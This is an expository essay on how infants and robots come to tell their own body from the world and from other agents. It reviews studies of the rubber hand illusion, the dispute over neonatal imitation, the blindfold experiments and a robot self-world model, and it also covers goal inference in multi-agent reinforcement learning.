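Infants may not need a motor command to detect double touch, since they seemed to respond differently to it even when someone else did most of the moving, but the evidence is weak. They may have responded to the difference between a hand sliding along the cheek and a fingertip at the corner of the mouth, rather than to whose hand it was. The other three measures of rooting showed no significant difference. Touraton and colleagues also recruited ten more infants after the first 19 had given a result close to the threshold of significance, which makes a chance finding more likely.

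### Touches that newborns see and feel

In *Body Perception in Newborns*, Filippetti, Johnson and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that did not involve the infants' own movements. Forty newborns between 12 and 103 hours old watched a recording of a five-month-old's face, in which a paintbrush stroked the cheek every ten seconds. An experimenter standing behind the newborn stroked its cheek with another brush. In one trial, the newborn felt each stroke at the same time as it saw one in the recording. In the other, it felt the stroke five seconds later. Half the newborns saw the face upright and half saw it upside down.

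The newborns looked at the upright face for an average of 54.5 seconds when the strokes matched and 39.3 seconds when they didn't. For the upside-down face, the averages were 40.8 and 46.4 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The newborns couldn't change the recordings, so they must have noticed the match between sight and touch without controlling what they saw. In a later experiment with 20 newborns, Filippetti, Orioli and colleagues (2015), in *Newborn Body Perception*, found that the babies also preferred to watch a face being stroked in the same place as their own.

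Filippetti and colleagues conclude from the results with the upside-down face that newborns respond to the match only when what they see relates to their own bodies. They say they don't know whether the newborns took the face on the screen to be their own. Newborns also respond differently to upright faces in general, so an upright face might have helped them follow the brush. The newborns looked at the upside-down face for almost as long overall as at the upright one, which makes it less likely that it bored them. A newborn has hardly ever seen its own face, so if it does relate the face on the screen to itself, something must already connect how a face looks with how it feels to have one.

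Awareness of the rest of the body seems to come later. *Cortical signatures of visual body representation develop in human infancy* reports brain recordings in which the effect of touch to the hand on infants' responses to what they saw developed only between four and eight months of age. It suggests that awareness of the body may begin with the face and spread to the limbs as infants learn to control them. If so, control would help to extend this awareness, even if it didn't help to start it.

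### The rubber hand

In 1998, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen tested whether matching sight and touch is enough to make something feel like one's own. Ten adults each rested their left arm on a table behind a screen, with a life-sized rubber arm in front of them. The experimenters stroked both hands with small paintbrushes, timing the strokes to match as closely as they could. After ten minutes, people reported feeling the touch where they saw the brush, as if the rubber hand had felt it. Eight of the ten described the rubber hand as their own, unprompted.

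Botvinick and Cohen then repeated the procedure for longer. They asked people to close their eyes and slide their right index finger along the underside of the table until it was below the left one. After synchronous stroking, people pointed 23 millimetres closer to the rubber hand than before. A control group, whose strokes were slightly out of time, pointed 13 millimetres further from it. The synchronous group reported the illusion 42% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the control group. Researchers use the term "proprioceptive drift" for the shift in where people feel their hand is.

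Nobody in the experiment moved the left hand, so a feeling of ownership doesn't have to come from control. In *The Development of a Flexible Bodily Representation*, Della Longa, Mento and Farroni (2021) found that children aged 6 to 11 also felt more strongly that a rubber hand was theirs when it was stroked in time with their own hand.

The feeling itself is hard to measure. NeuroBanter's *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020) describes studies at Sussex that re-examined both the drift and what people report. It notes that claims about ownership usually rest on people agreeing with statements such as "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand". People may agree because they guess that the experimenter hopes they will. Comparison with out-of-time stroking doesn't fully rule this out, because people may also guess that it is supposed to produce a weaker illusion.

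Even if the reports are accurate, adults in the experiment already know what arms look like and where they attach. Filippetti and colleagues mention that the illusion weakens when the rubber hand lies in a position that a real hand couldn't take. The experiment shows that matching sensations can alter a person's existing sense of their body, but an infant first has to identify its body.

### A simulated robot under a mobile

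*Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* (Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a learner could do this by matching what it sees with what it feels. The simulated humanoid robot lies on its back under a revolving ring of coloured boxes, like an infant under a mobile. It has 23 joints and a camera in its head, and it babbles with its arms, moving each hand towards one random position after another.

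A neural network, which Manneschi and colleagues call the correlation layer, receives the camera picture, a measure of how much each point in the picture is moving, and the positions and speeds of the joints. It doesn't receive the robot's commands. It works as follows:

1. It compresses the picture and the joint signals into a list of numbers, the self code.
2. It separately compresses the picture alone into a second list, the world code.
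3. From the self code it has to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the joints and also draw a picture. From the world code it only has to draw a picture.
4. It blends the two pictures using a mask, which gives every point a value between 0 and 1:

   final picture = mask × self picture + (1 − mask) × world picture

5. It adjusts its connections to reduce the errors in the final picture and in the joint signals. A further penalty discourages sudden jumps in the self code.

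The network is given no labels for which parts of the picture are the robot. The separation comes from step 3. How the arms look depends on the positions of the joints, so a self code that holds those positions already holds most of what the network needs to draw the arms. It would need extra information to place the coloured boxes, because their positions can't be worked out from the joints, so it is easier to leave the boxes to the world code. The mask comes from the self picture, with values closest to 1 where that picture is brightest, so it ends up marking out the body.

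For the first 10,000 rounds of training, Manneschi and colleagues switched off the world code, and the self code learned a rough outline of the body. They then trained both codes together, up to 100,000 rounds, and the outline quickly became more accurate. The trained network could draw the robot's body from the joint signals alone about as well as from the joints and the camera together, and only slightly worse from the camera alone. Some of the torso appeared in the world picture because it hardly moved and so was easy to draw without the joint signals.

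Manneschi and colleagues then froze the correlation layer and trained a second network, a forward model, on top of it. The forward model takes the self code and the robot's intended movements and predicts how the self code will change. Its predictions became less accurate further into the future, but the predicted outline of the body was still close to 90% accurate after 100 steps.

They describe the predictive layer as learning faster when the correlation layer is already in place. The main evidence is that training in stages took about 98% fewer arithmetic operations than end-to-end training, in which prediction errors adjust both layers at once. This is a saving in computation, not in the amount of experience the robot needed, and end-to-end training gave more accurate results. The other versions they tried are more informative about what the separation of self from world depends on.

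| Version of the training | Telling body from world in the picture | Predicting the joints |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, in stages | Reliable | Good |
| World code on from the start | Poor: nearly everything goes through the world code | Still adequate |
| Both layers trained together | Similar, but weaker from the camera alone | Similar |
| End-to-end | Better | Better |
| No joint signals as input | Poor | Much worse |
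| End-to-end, no joint signals as input | Poor | Surprisingly good |

Removing the joint signals ruined the separation of body from world in the picture, as one would expect if the body is what the robot both feels and sees. The table also shows that a network can predict its own joints fairly well without making that separation. This resembles Ye's finding that a network could allow for its own actions without keeping a readable record of having acted, so good prediction doesn't guarantee a representation of the self that the rest of the system can use.

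Manneschi and colleagues made the body come before control in the standard version, but training both layers together worked nearly as well, so the results don't show that this order is necessary. The self code did need a head start over the world code. They suggest that poor eyesight gives newborns a similar head start. Newborns see little clearly beyond about 30 centimetres, so their own hands and nearby faces stand out from everything else.

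### What the designers built in

The network would have learned the same things from passive movement as from the robot's babbling, though Manneschi and colleagues didn't test this. The correlation layer receives only pictures and joint signals, and these would have been the same if a machine out of view had swung the arms through the same movements.

The arms do have to move somehow, as the case of the torso shows. Someone who moves a real infant's arm usually holds it. The infant's joint angles then predict the position of that person's hand about as well as that of the infant's own hand, so a network of this kind would probably draw both as part of the self. An infant that waves its own arm in empty air gets much clearer evidence of what belongs to its body. Control would therefore help such a learner even if it had no information about its own commands, because it could make varied movements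 without anyone holding it.

The rattle on the ribbon would cause similar trouble, since it follows the arm and the simulation had nothing like it. The network also has no sense of touch, so it couldn't use double touch to exclude the rattle. Manneschi and colleagues say their design could take in touch as well. Adding it would be a good test of whether the two kinds of matching together can find the edge of the body.

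The designers also made the task easier. They supplied the two codes and decided which should learn first. The background was black, the robot's head could not turn, and the only other thing in view was the mobile. An ordinary program moved the hands to their targets, so the robot did not have to learn how to babble. Most importantly, the joint signals arrived on a separate channel that the designers had already assigned to the self. Manneschi and colleagues acknowledge this, reasoning that such signals come from inside the body, and they describe the network as extending the self to parts of the visual world. An infant may get the same help from its anatomy, since its nerves carry signals only from its own joints. But this account assumes a self that already includes the felt body, and explains only how that self comes to include the seen one.

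### "Is this my body?" and "Did I do it?"

In *Building a robotic self*, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026) treat body and control as separate problems. They say a robot with a minimal self needs mechanisms that answer two questions, "is this my body?" and "did I do it?", which they take from a 2021 paper by Pablo Lanillos and Marcel van Gerven. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, for instance, the patient's answer is yes to the first question and no to the second.

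Butz and colleagues divide the question about the body into where the body is and what it looks like. To work out where its hand is, a robot combines what it sees with what it feels and gives more weight to the more precise sense. In a simplified form,

estimated position = w × seen position + (1 − w) × felt position,

where w is the weight on vision. Suppose a rubber hand lies 15 centimetres to the right of the robot's real one and w is 0.2. The robot then places its hand 3 centimetres too far to the right. People usually have precise vision and noisy proprioception, while in robots it is typically the other way round. Lanillos and other colleagues had earlier repeated the rubber hand experiment on a robot, and its estimate drifted towards the fake hand much as people's do.

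The illusion involves ownership as well as drift. Della Longa and colleagues note that drift concerns where the body is, while ownership concerns whose it is, and that the two seem to develop at different rates in childhood. A robot can misjudge where its hand is without anything in it registering the hand as its own. The method also assumes a good deal about the body in advance. Butz and colleagues make every estimate depend on a "contextual frame", which here includes the shape and appearance that the robot currently assumes its body has. They call working out the frame itself the hardest open problem and leave it for future work. A robot that starts with a frame for its own body can find out where its hand is without having to discover that it has a hand.

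Butz and colleagues expect an agent to learn about its body first because the effects of its movements on its body are the easiest to predict, so they don't think that the body comes before control either. The robot they describe as recognising itself in a mirror uses its commands to predict what it should see, so it identifies its body partly by checking what it did.

They also propose a test that involves both questions. An agent sees three arms on a screen, two of them fake, and a hammer appears over one. The agent's proprioception is too noisy to identify which arm is its own. It should raise a finger, see which arm moves, and pull that arm away if the hammer is over it.

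## Understanding others from one's own case

An infant that has identified its own body still has to distinguish the other person's hand above the cot from the motor-driven mobile. It neither controls nor feels the movement of either one. One old idea is that the infant tells them apart by using itself as a model. It knows from its own reaching that a reach goes with wanting something, so when it sees another hand reach, it supposes that the other person wants something too.

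For this to work, the infant has to notice that the two reaches are alike, and this kind of matching is hard. An infant can't see its own face, for example, so it has to match what it feels there to what it sees on other people's faces. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. The newborns who preferred to watch a face being stroked in time with their own may already have part of the solution.

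### Meltzoff's "like me" account

The American psychologist Andrew Meltzoff (2005), in *Imitation and Other Minds*, set out the best-known modern version of the idea in three steps:

1. Infants can match the acts they see to acts of their own from birth. When an adult puts out her tongue, a newborn registers the sight in the same terms as the feeling of moving its own tongue.
2. Infants learn from everyday experience which of their own mental states go with which acts. An infant that strains towards a toy wants the toy, feels the effort and screws up its face, and this happens many times.
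3. When infants see someone else act as they have acted, they project onto that person the state that usually goes with the act in their own case.

An infant that sees a visitor straining to reach a rattle under the cot would therefore take her to want the rattle. Meltzoff applies the account to states that show in bodily behaviour, namely purposes, desires, seeing and basic emotions. He thinks children must develop further before they can understand false beliefs, or understand that another person's thoughts and feelings may differ from their own. The latter is probably beyond young infants.

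Meltzoff has some evidence that infants notice when others act as they do. In one experiment, 14-month-olds sat with two adults. Whenever an infant did something on a fixed list, one adult immediately copied it while the other did something different. The infants looked longer and smiled more at the adult who copied them, and timing can't explain the preference because both adults responded at the same moment. Some infants also seemed to test the copier by suddenly freezing or switching to another movement while staring at the adult. Meltzoff saw this testing behavior in infants as young as about nine months. *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* reports it in six-month-olds, who did it more often with an adult who copied them than with one who responded promptly without copying.

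Other experiments suggest that infants recognize the goal of a movement. Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying to pull a toy dumbbell apart, but his hands kept slipping off the ends. These infants were more likely to pull it apart than infants who hadn't seen the attempt. When mechanical pincers made the same movements and slipped off, infants were no more likely to pull it apart than if they had seen nothing. The dumbbell stayed in one piece throughout the adult's attempts, which counts against critics' suggestion that infants in experiments like this learn what an object can do by watching it.

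The dumbbell experiment doesn't show how the infants came to understand failed attempts. They may have drawn on their own failures, as Meltzoff thinks, or learned from watching other people try, fail and try again. Researchers can test this by changing what an infant has experienced for itself and seeing whether it then understands other people differently.

### Analogy, simulation and likeness

Meltzoff's account resembles two others that also start from oneself, but each of the three needs a different step.

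The oldest account is the argument from analogy, which philosophers associate with John Stuart Mill. I notice that when a pin pricks me, I feel pain and then cry out. When I see a pin prick another body like mine and hear it cry out, I conclude that pain came between the prick and the cry. An infant could hardly reason this way, because the argument requires an explicit inference and the idea that another person could feel pain. The inference is also weak, since it generalises from a single case to everybody else.

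According to simulation theory, which the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Robert Gordon developed in different versions, I use my own mind as a model of someone else's. I imagine being in her situation, decide what I would do, and expect her to do the same. I don't need general rules about how minds work, but I do need to set aside my own wants and knowledge. For example, if I know that the rattle is in the drawer and she doesn't, I have to ignore what I know.

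The "like me" account depends on a match between the acts infants see others perform and the acts they feel themselves perform. Given that match, Meltzoff says, infants find meaning in other people's acts without step-by-step formal reasoning, because they process the other person as "like me".

*Neonatal Imitation* questions whether this removes the inference. It divides Meltzoff's account into two operations: recognising that the other person is like me, and inferring that she therefore has the kinds of mental states I have. It contrasts this with direct perception, in which an infant's own ability to reach shapes how it sees, so that it sees someone else's reach as aimed at something without registering any likeness between them. Both accounts predict that learning to act will change how infants see other people's actions, so evidence of such a change supports them equally.

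### Do newborns imitate?

Meltzoff's first step rests largely on experiments in which newborns seem to copy facial movements. Newborns have never seen their own faces, so if they can copy someone else's movements, they didn't learn to do it by watching themselves. Older infants certainly imitate. Among 14-month-olds who saw an adult touch a box with his forehead, 67% did the same a week later, while none of the infants in the control groups did. But 14-month-olds have had more than a year to learn how their own movements look.

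In the first of two experiments in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1977), six infants aged 12 to 17 days saw an adult push out his lips, open his mouth, put out his tongue and move his fingers one after another. Volunteers then watched videos of the infants without knowing which gesture each had just seen. They judged that an infant was imitating a gesture most often when the infant had just seen that gesture. But the adult sometimes repeated a gesture in case the infant had missed it, so he could have unwittingly kept going until the infant happened to make the same gesture.

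The second experiment ruled out this possibility. Twelve infants aged 16 to 21 days sucked a pacifier while the adult either put out his tongue or opened his mouth. He then made his face blank, took out the pacifier and waited for two and a half minutes. The infants made each gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing the other. Mere excitement at a moving face would have produced the same response to both gestures.

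Meltzoff and Moore preferred the explanation that infants represent what they see and what they feel in a common form, and adjust their movements until the two match. They considered two others. Adults were unlikely to have rewarded the infants for copying, because the experimenter kept a blank face and the parents didn't know what the study was about. Fixed reflexes were also unlikely, because the infants' responses varied too much and each of the four gestures would need its own reflex. Meltzoff later added that infants who see a tongue often move their own tongues inside their mouths before they manage to put them out, as if they knew which part to move before they knew how to move it.

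Other laboratories got mixed results. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes a review by Moshe Anisfeld that found an effect in 12 of 23 tests of tongue protrusion but only 3 of 16 tests of mouth opening. If newborns reliably match only tongue protrusion, they may not be imitating at all. Susan Jones found that four-week-olds also put out their tongues more when they heard music, which suggests that they do it whenever something interests them.

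Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, therefore compared each gesture with many others. They tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks. The infants saw eleven displays. Nine were human gestures, including facial expressions, hand movements and sounds, and two were moving objects, a spoon poking through a tube and a box opening. An infant that imitates should stick out its tongue more often when it sees someone do so than when it sees any of the other ten displays.

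None of the nine gestures met this standard. Tongue protrusion came closest. The infants put out their tongues more often when shown a tongue than when shown seven of the other displays, but not significantly more often than when shown an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. When Oostenbroek and colleagues used the open mouth as the only comparison, as many earlier studies had, the infants seemed to imitate at one week and at nine weeks. Oostenbroek and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies had found imitation because they used too few comparisons.

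Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed 11 flaws in this study. For example, the infants saw 11 displays in quick succession, each for no more than 30 seconds. They sat on the experimenter's lap without proper support, and some were drowsy. One of the sounds was an "ee", which newborns can't produce. Meltzoff and colleagues also reanalysed the data and reported that infants imitated tongue protrusion at all four ages. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls this reanalysis "statistically liberal". It also found that how much newborns appeared to imitate did not predict their early social behaviour, though one might expect it to if imitation were the foundation of that behaviour.

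Much of the disagreement about tongue protrusion is over whether it counts as imitation only if infants do it more when they see someone else do it than when they see other moving faces. If so, the infants in the 2016 study may just have been putting out their tongues at lively faces. Oostenbroek and colleagues point out that this explanation also has a difficulty, because the infants didn't respond in the same way to faces that were making sounds.

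The 2021 meta-analysis *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, pooled 336 results from 33 groups of newborns. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.68 standard deviations in favour of imitation, but results varied greatly between studies. None of the 13 features of method that earlier reviewers had proposed as reasons explained this variation, but the institution of a study's corresponding author did. Some laboratories may be using an effective method that nobody has identified, or newborns may not imitate and the positive average may come from researchers' freedom in how they collect and analyse data.

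Both sides of this dispute have a stake in it. All seven researchers behind the meta-analysis had worked on the 2016 study. Emese Nagy, who took part in the 2018 reanalysis, later tested 42 infants no more than three days old with other colleagues. They reported in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (Nagy, Pilling and colleagues, 2019) that the newborns imitated tongue protrusion, a tilt of the head and finger gestures. Because the effect depends on who looks for it, newborn imitation is for now too uncertain to support Meltzoff's first step.

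### Learning the match from other people

The rest of the account could still hold without newborn imitation if infants learned early enough to match the acts they see to the acts they feel themselves perform. The British psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that they learn this by association, when they repeatedly see an act at about the same time as they perform it. They can learn to match hand movements by watching their own hands, but for facial movements they need a mirror or another person who copies them, as parents often do. When a baby opens its mouth and its mother opens hers in reply, the baby sees an open mouth while it feels its own mouth open.

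On this account, the link between matching acts isn't special, and a baby whose mother always answered an open mouth with a wrinkled nose would link those two acts instead. In 2007 Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes tested a similar prediction in adults. Watching someone move an index finger normally makes the muscle of your own index finger slightly readier to move. The researchers trained people to move the little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. After this training, seeing an index finger move readied the muscle of the little finger more. The experiment shows that experience can reverse the link in adults, but not that infants acquire it through experience.

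The same question arises about mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else grasp it. Meltzoff accepted that monkeys might acquire them by watching their own hands. He suggested raising monkeys in collars that hide their hands, to see whether the neurons develop anyway. He regarded human newborns as a natural version of this experiment, because they can't see their own faces. If newborns don't copy faces, they no longer provide evidence that the link between seeing and doing is innate.

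Meltzoff and Marshall (2020) reviewed six experiments that recorded infants' brain activity, and they argue that young infants represent their own and other people's bodily acts in comparable terms. Heyes could agree, since she and Meltzoff differ mainly over where this ability comes from. Its origin matters for how an agent comes to know itself, because if infants can match other people's acts to their own from birth, they can start from their own case and use it to understand others. On Heyes's account, an infant without a mirror needs someone to copy it before it can tell which facial expression it sees corresponds to the one it feels itself making.

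### Sticky mittens

Meltzoff's second and third steps imply that infants should understand an action better once they have performed it. Most three-month-olds can't yet grasp things. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave some of them mittens with Velcro on the palms, so that toys stuck when the infants swiped at them. After a few minutes of play, the infants watched an adult reach repeatedly for one of two toys.

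Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters swapped the positions of the toys. The adult then reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy, which was now in the old place. Infants look longer at what surprises them. Those who had played with the mittens looked longer when the adult reached for the other toy, which suggests they had seen her earlier reaches as aimed at a particular toy rather than a particular place. Infants who watched the adult before they played with the mittens showed no such difference.

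The infants who played first had also seen more of the mittens and toys before the test, so familiarity might explain some of the result. *Shifting goals* addresses this by examining what infants learn from performing and from watching actions that take several steps to reach a goal. It concludes that infants' own actions change their sensitivity to how other people's actions are organised, but notes that its findings are not direct evidence about what happens in the brain.

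Later work has cast more doubt on whether the mittens help infants to reach. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, assigned 96 three-month-olds in Sweden to two weeks of daily practice with the mittens, two weeks of watching, or no training. Practice with the mittens did not improve reaching. In *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching*, infants practised with either sticky or ordinary mittens. Both groups came to reach more for toys they were looking at, but only the group with ordinary mittens did so significantly more than infants who had no practice.

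These results concern skill at reaching, whereas the 2005 study concerned understanding someone else's reach after only a few minutes of play. An infant might learn what reaching is for without getting any better at it. Still, the method has a problem if the mittens don't reliably do what Needham and her colleagues first designed them to do. *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical appraisal of the literature, treats the mittens' effects on reaching separately from their effects on how infants perceive other people. There is also some evidence that infants attribute goals before they can reach at all, which would mean that experience of reaching can help but isn't necessary.

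### The trick blindfold

The blindfold experiments give infants an experience they can't get by watching other people. One-year-olds often look where an adult turns, but less often when her eyes are closed. Yet they mistakenly follow her when she wears a blindfold. Meltzoff suggests that infants understand closed eyes because they know what happens when they close their own, but they have no such experience of blindfolds.

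He and Rechele Brooks gave one-year-olds this experience by holding a blindfold over their eyes and taking it away again. When these infants then saw an adult put on the blindfold, they no longer looked where she turned. Infants who had only handled the blindfold still made the mistake of looking there. But losing sight of everything might just have made the first group less inclined to look around when the blindfold appeared again.

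In 2008, Meltzoff and Brooks tested 18-month-olds, who usually understand that a person in a blindfold can't see. They used a trick blindfold that looked opaque from the outside but that the wearer could see through. Infants who had worn the trick blindfold followed the head turns of an adult wearing it more often than infants who had worn an ordinary blindfold or none.

The trick blindfold is the key control because it separates what infants have seen other people do from what they have experienced themselves. An adult looks and behaves the same in either blindfold, and both groups of infants had worn one, so the only relevant difference was what the infants could see while wearing it. No rule learned by watching people in blindfolds could explain why the two groups treated the adult differently. Heyes herself had proposed a similar test for chimpanzees in 1998, using goggles.

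Atsushi Senju and colleagues (2011) used the same idea to study false beliefs. Eighteen-month-olds first wore either an ordinary or a trick blindfold. They then watched a person see an object go into a box and put on a blindfold, and a puppet took the object away while she was wearing it. Infants who had worn the ordinary blindfold looked towards the box, as if they expected her to reach for the object there. Those who had worn the trick blindfold didn't show this expectation. The result goes further than Meltzoff's account of young infants, in which an understanding of false beliefs develops later. It should be treated with some caution, though, because researchers have had trouble repeating other false-belief studies that depend on where infants look in advance.

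The blindfold studies are the best evidence in this group that infants use their own experience to understand others, but they don't show that the idea of seeing comes from the infant's own case. An infant that already knew that people can see through windows but not through walls could have learned only whether the cloth can be seen through, and then applied what it knew about people.

### Programs that ask what they would have done

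Using oneself as a model is also a practical way for a program to work out what another program is trying to do. Roberta Raileanu and three colleagues built such a program in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The program has a policy, a rule that takes a situation and a goal and gives the probability of each possible action. The program works as follows:

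1. It learns the policy by trial and reward while pursuing its own goals.
2. When it meets another agent, it puts that agent's situation into the same policy, together with a guess at that agent's goal.
3. It compares the action that the policy favours with the action that the other agent takes.
4. It leaves the policy unchanged and adjusts the guess until the policy would have been likely to produce that action.
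5. It takes the guess into account when it chooses its own next action.

Raileanu and her colleagues used games in which each agent knew only its own goal but its reward depended on both agents' goals. They found that agents learned to play better when they used their guesses about each other, whether they cooperated or competed.

The principle is easier to see in a simplified form:

probability of a goal, given an action ∝ probability of the goal × probability that I would take that action if I had that goal

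Suppose a rattle lies on the left and a blanket on the right, and an infant sees a visitor's hand move left. If the infant wanted the rattle, it would move left 80% of the time, and if it wanted the blanket, 20% of the time. If it expects the visitor to act the same way and both goals seemed equally likely at first, it should now think there is an 80% chance that the visitor wants the rattle. After a second movement to the left, this rises to about 94%.

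The method goes wrong when the other agent's knowledge differs from the infant's. Suppose the visitor left the rattle in the cot and a parent has since moved it to a drawer. The visitor comes back and reaches into the cot for the rattle. The infant knows the rattle is in the drawer, so it would reach into the cot only, say, 5% of the time if it wanted the rattle, compared with 90% if it wanted the blanket. It will therefore be about 95% sure that the visitor wants the blanket, and more reaches into the cot will make it surer still.

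To avoid this error, the agent has to run its policy on what the visitor knows instead of what it knows itself. It then has to infer both her goal and her knowledge from each movement, and the same reach may fit several combinations of the two. Simulation theory requires this step, which Meltzoff doubts young infants can take. The method also fails if the other agent wants something that isn't among the goals the program considers, or if its body or skills are so different that it would pursue the same goal in another way.

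*A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* applies a related idea to robots. It proposes that a robot should work out what a person is trying to achieve and then achieve it by its own means, instead of copying the path of the person's arm. The approach is modelled on infants who, faced with a dumbbell too big for their hands, pulled it apart by gripping one end between their knees. Programs that play together can infer each other's aims in other ways. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Raileanu's method alongside work on inferring another agent's subgoals and on reasoning backwards from its actions to its plans.

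Raileanu's program is also told which thing on the screen is the other agent, whereas an infant has to find this out. The method cannot conclude that something has no goal. Given the motor-driven mobile, it would choose whichever goal best fitted the turning, even if none fitted well.

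## Recognising agents by how they behave

An infant could also pick out another person's hand above the cot without comparing it to anything of its own. The hand starts moving without being touched. It waves when the infant waves, and it takes the shortest path to the blanket, going around any toy in the way. An infant that looked for these signs could recognise agents before it had ever reached for anything itself.

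Adults see agents even in shapes without limbs or faces. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film of two triangles and a circle moving, and viewers describe the large triangle as chasing the other two shapes. That impression must come from how the shapes move. Viewers might still be likening the chase to chases of their own, so the film doesn't refute Meltzoff. A better test needs observers who have never done what they are watching, such as infants too young to reach.

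### Moving without a push

Babies only a couple of days old turn towards shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed, according to *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of how people come to see simple shapes as alive.

Demirel, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2021), in *Distinguishing Self, Other, and Autonomy From Visual Feedback*, asked how little a learner needs to see which things move themselves. They simulated two robot arms facing each other across a ball on a track. The arms moved at random and sometimes pushed the ball, while a program followed three points on each arm and one on the ball.

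The program first measured how closely the points' velocities varied together over 50,000 moments. Points on the same arm tend to move together, so each arm formed a cluster. From these clusters, the learner can tell that there are two bodies but not which one is its own. To identify the learner's body, Demirel and colleagues correlated the points with its motor signals, so this step still relies on control. They think such simple sorting comes before any forward model. They point out that if someone reverses the controls of a video game, the player wrongly predicts where her character will go but still knows which character is hers.

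Correlation can't show whether the arm moved the ball or the ball moved the arm, because it is the same in both directions. Demirel and colleagues therefore added a measure they call acceleration transfer. When an arm hits the ball, the arm loses acceleration while the ball gains it. At each moment the program subtracts one point's acceleration from the other's, and it counts the result only if the two accelerations have opposite signs and neither is close to zero. Then it draws an arrow from the point that lost acceleration to the point that gained it. In their simulation the arrows led only to the ball, which marked it as something that could not move by itself.

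Acceleration transfer scored between 0.89 and 0.91 in five of seven scenarios, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. In the other two, the arm that wasn't pushing the ball moved at random in both directions, and the score fell to 0.78 and 0.77. Two older statistical measures of whether one series of events drives another did worse overall, with scores of 0.48 to 0.91 for transfer entropy and 0.16 to 0.67 for Granger causality. Although acceleration transfer is meant for the first months of life, it gave many false alarms when the arms babbled jerkily, because one point often happened to slow down just as another sped up.

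A learner that identified agents by self-started movement would group the motor-driven mobile with people, because its motor is hidden and nothing visible pushes it.

### A furry object that answers

Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, tested whether infants are more likely to treat an object as an agent if it responds to them. They sat 12-month-olds opposite a brown, furry object about the size of a dog. For some infants, it beeped when they made a noise and flashed a light when they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed just as much, but on a schedule recorded from another infant's session. In each case the object either had eyes, a nose and ears or had no face. A fifth group met a friendly adult stranger. After a minute, the object or person beeped and turned 45 degrees to one side, and the experimenters checked whether the infants looked that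 way more often than the other way.

| What the infant faced | Looks in the direction of the turn, minus looks the other way |
|---|---|
| A person who responded | 1.62 |
| An object with a face that responded | 1.54 |
| An object without a face that responded | 1.35 |
| An object with a face that did not respond | 1.18 |
| An object without a face that did not respond | −0.46 |

Only the last score could be due to chance. The faceless object that ignored the infants turned by itself like the others, so moving by itself was not enough to make infants follow its turns. When a faceless object responded to the infants, they followed its turns almost as much as a person's. They also followed an object that had a face but didn't respond to them, so infants of this age don't rely on behaviour alone.

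Johnson and colleagues say their results don't settle whether infants who look where an object turns suppose that it sees anything. They mention an earlier study in which adults watched someone interact with the same object. The adults explained its turning by what it wanted or was looking at in exactly the conditions where infants followed it. When it had no face and didn't respond, most adults described it as a brown thing that made noise and turned.

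An infant that identified itself by control alone would also have some reason to count the responsive object as part of itself. The object beeped whenever the infant made a noise, so it had a high agency gain, like the rattle on the ribbon. Perhaps an agent differs from a part of the self in that it responds but also does things nobody prompted, such as turning away. The experiment can't confirm this, because every object in it turned unprompted. Responding to someone else may also be a different cue from responding to the infant. Beier and Carey (2013) found that infants take more account of the context when they only watch an exchange, and the paper infers that a separate mechanism is at work.

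### The ball that jumps when nothing is in the way

The clearest difference between the visitor's hand and the mobile is that the hand changes course when circumstances change. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues tested whether infants notice this. They repeatedly showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small ball jumped over an obstacle to reach a large ball. Then they removed the obstacle. In one test film the small ball jumped exactly as before, and in the other it went straight to the large ball.

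The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen that movement many times. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest available way to its goal. A control group that had first seen the small ball jump with nothing in its way showed no preference between the two test films. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that infants just find jumping more interesting than rolling. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) note in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that other researchers have repeated the result with people, puppets and different shapes.

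György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, two of the researchers, explained this by the teleological stance. On this account, infants assume that an action is an efficient way to reach a goal in the physical situation, so they can work out the third from any two of the action, the goal and the situation. In a later experiment by the same group, one-year-olds saw a ball jump as it passed behind a screen. When the screen was then removed, they looked longer if there was no obstacle behind it.

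The teleological stance doesn't require any idea of a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates this with the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. The usual answer, "to get to the other side", mentions only the road and where the chicken ended up. Saying that the chicken wanted to be on the other side adds a mental state. Gergely and Csibra think children start with the first kind of explanation and later extend it to the second. Until they do, they will misunderstand the actions of people who are mistaken. If the rattle is now in the drawer, a visitor who reaches for it in the cot isn't acting efficiently, and an infant with only the teleological stance can't explain the reach by the visitor's false belief.

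The stance doesn't require self-started movement either. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports that infants are more likely to attribute goals to things that visibly move themselves, but can also do so without seeing what set a thing in motion.

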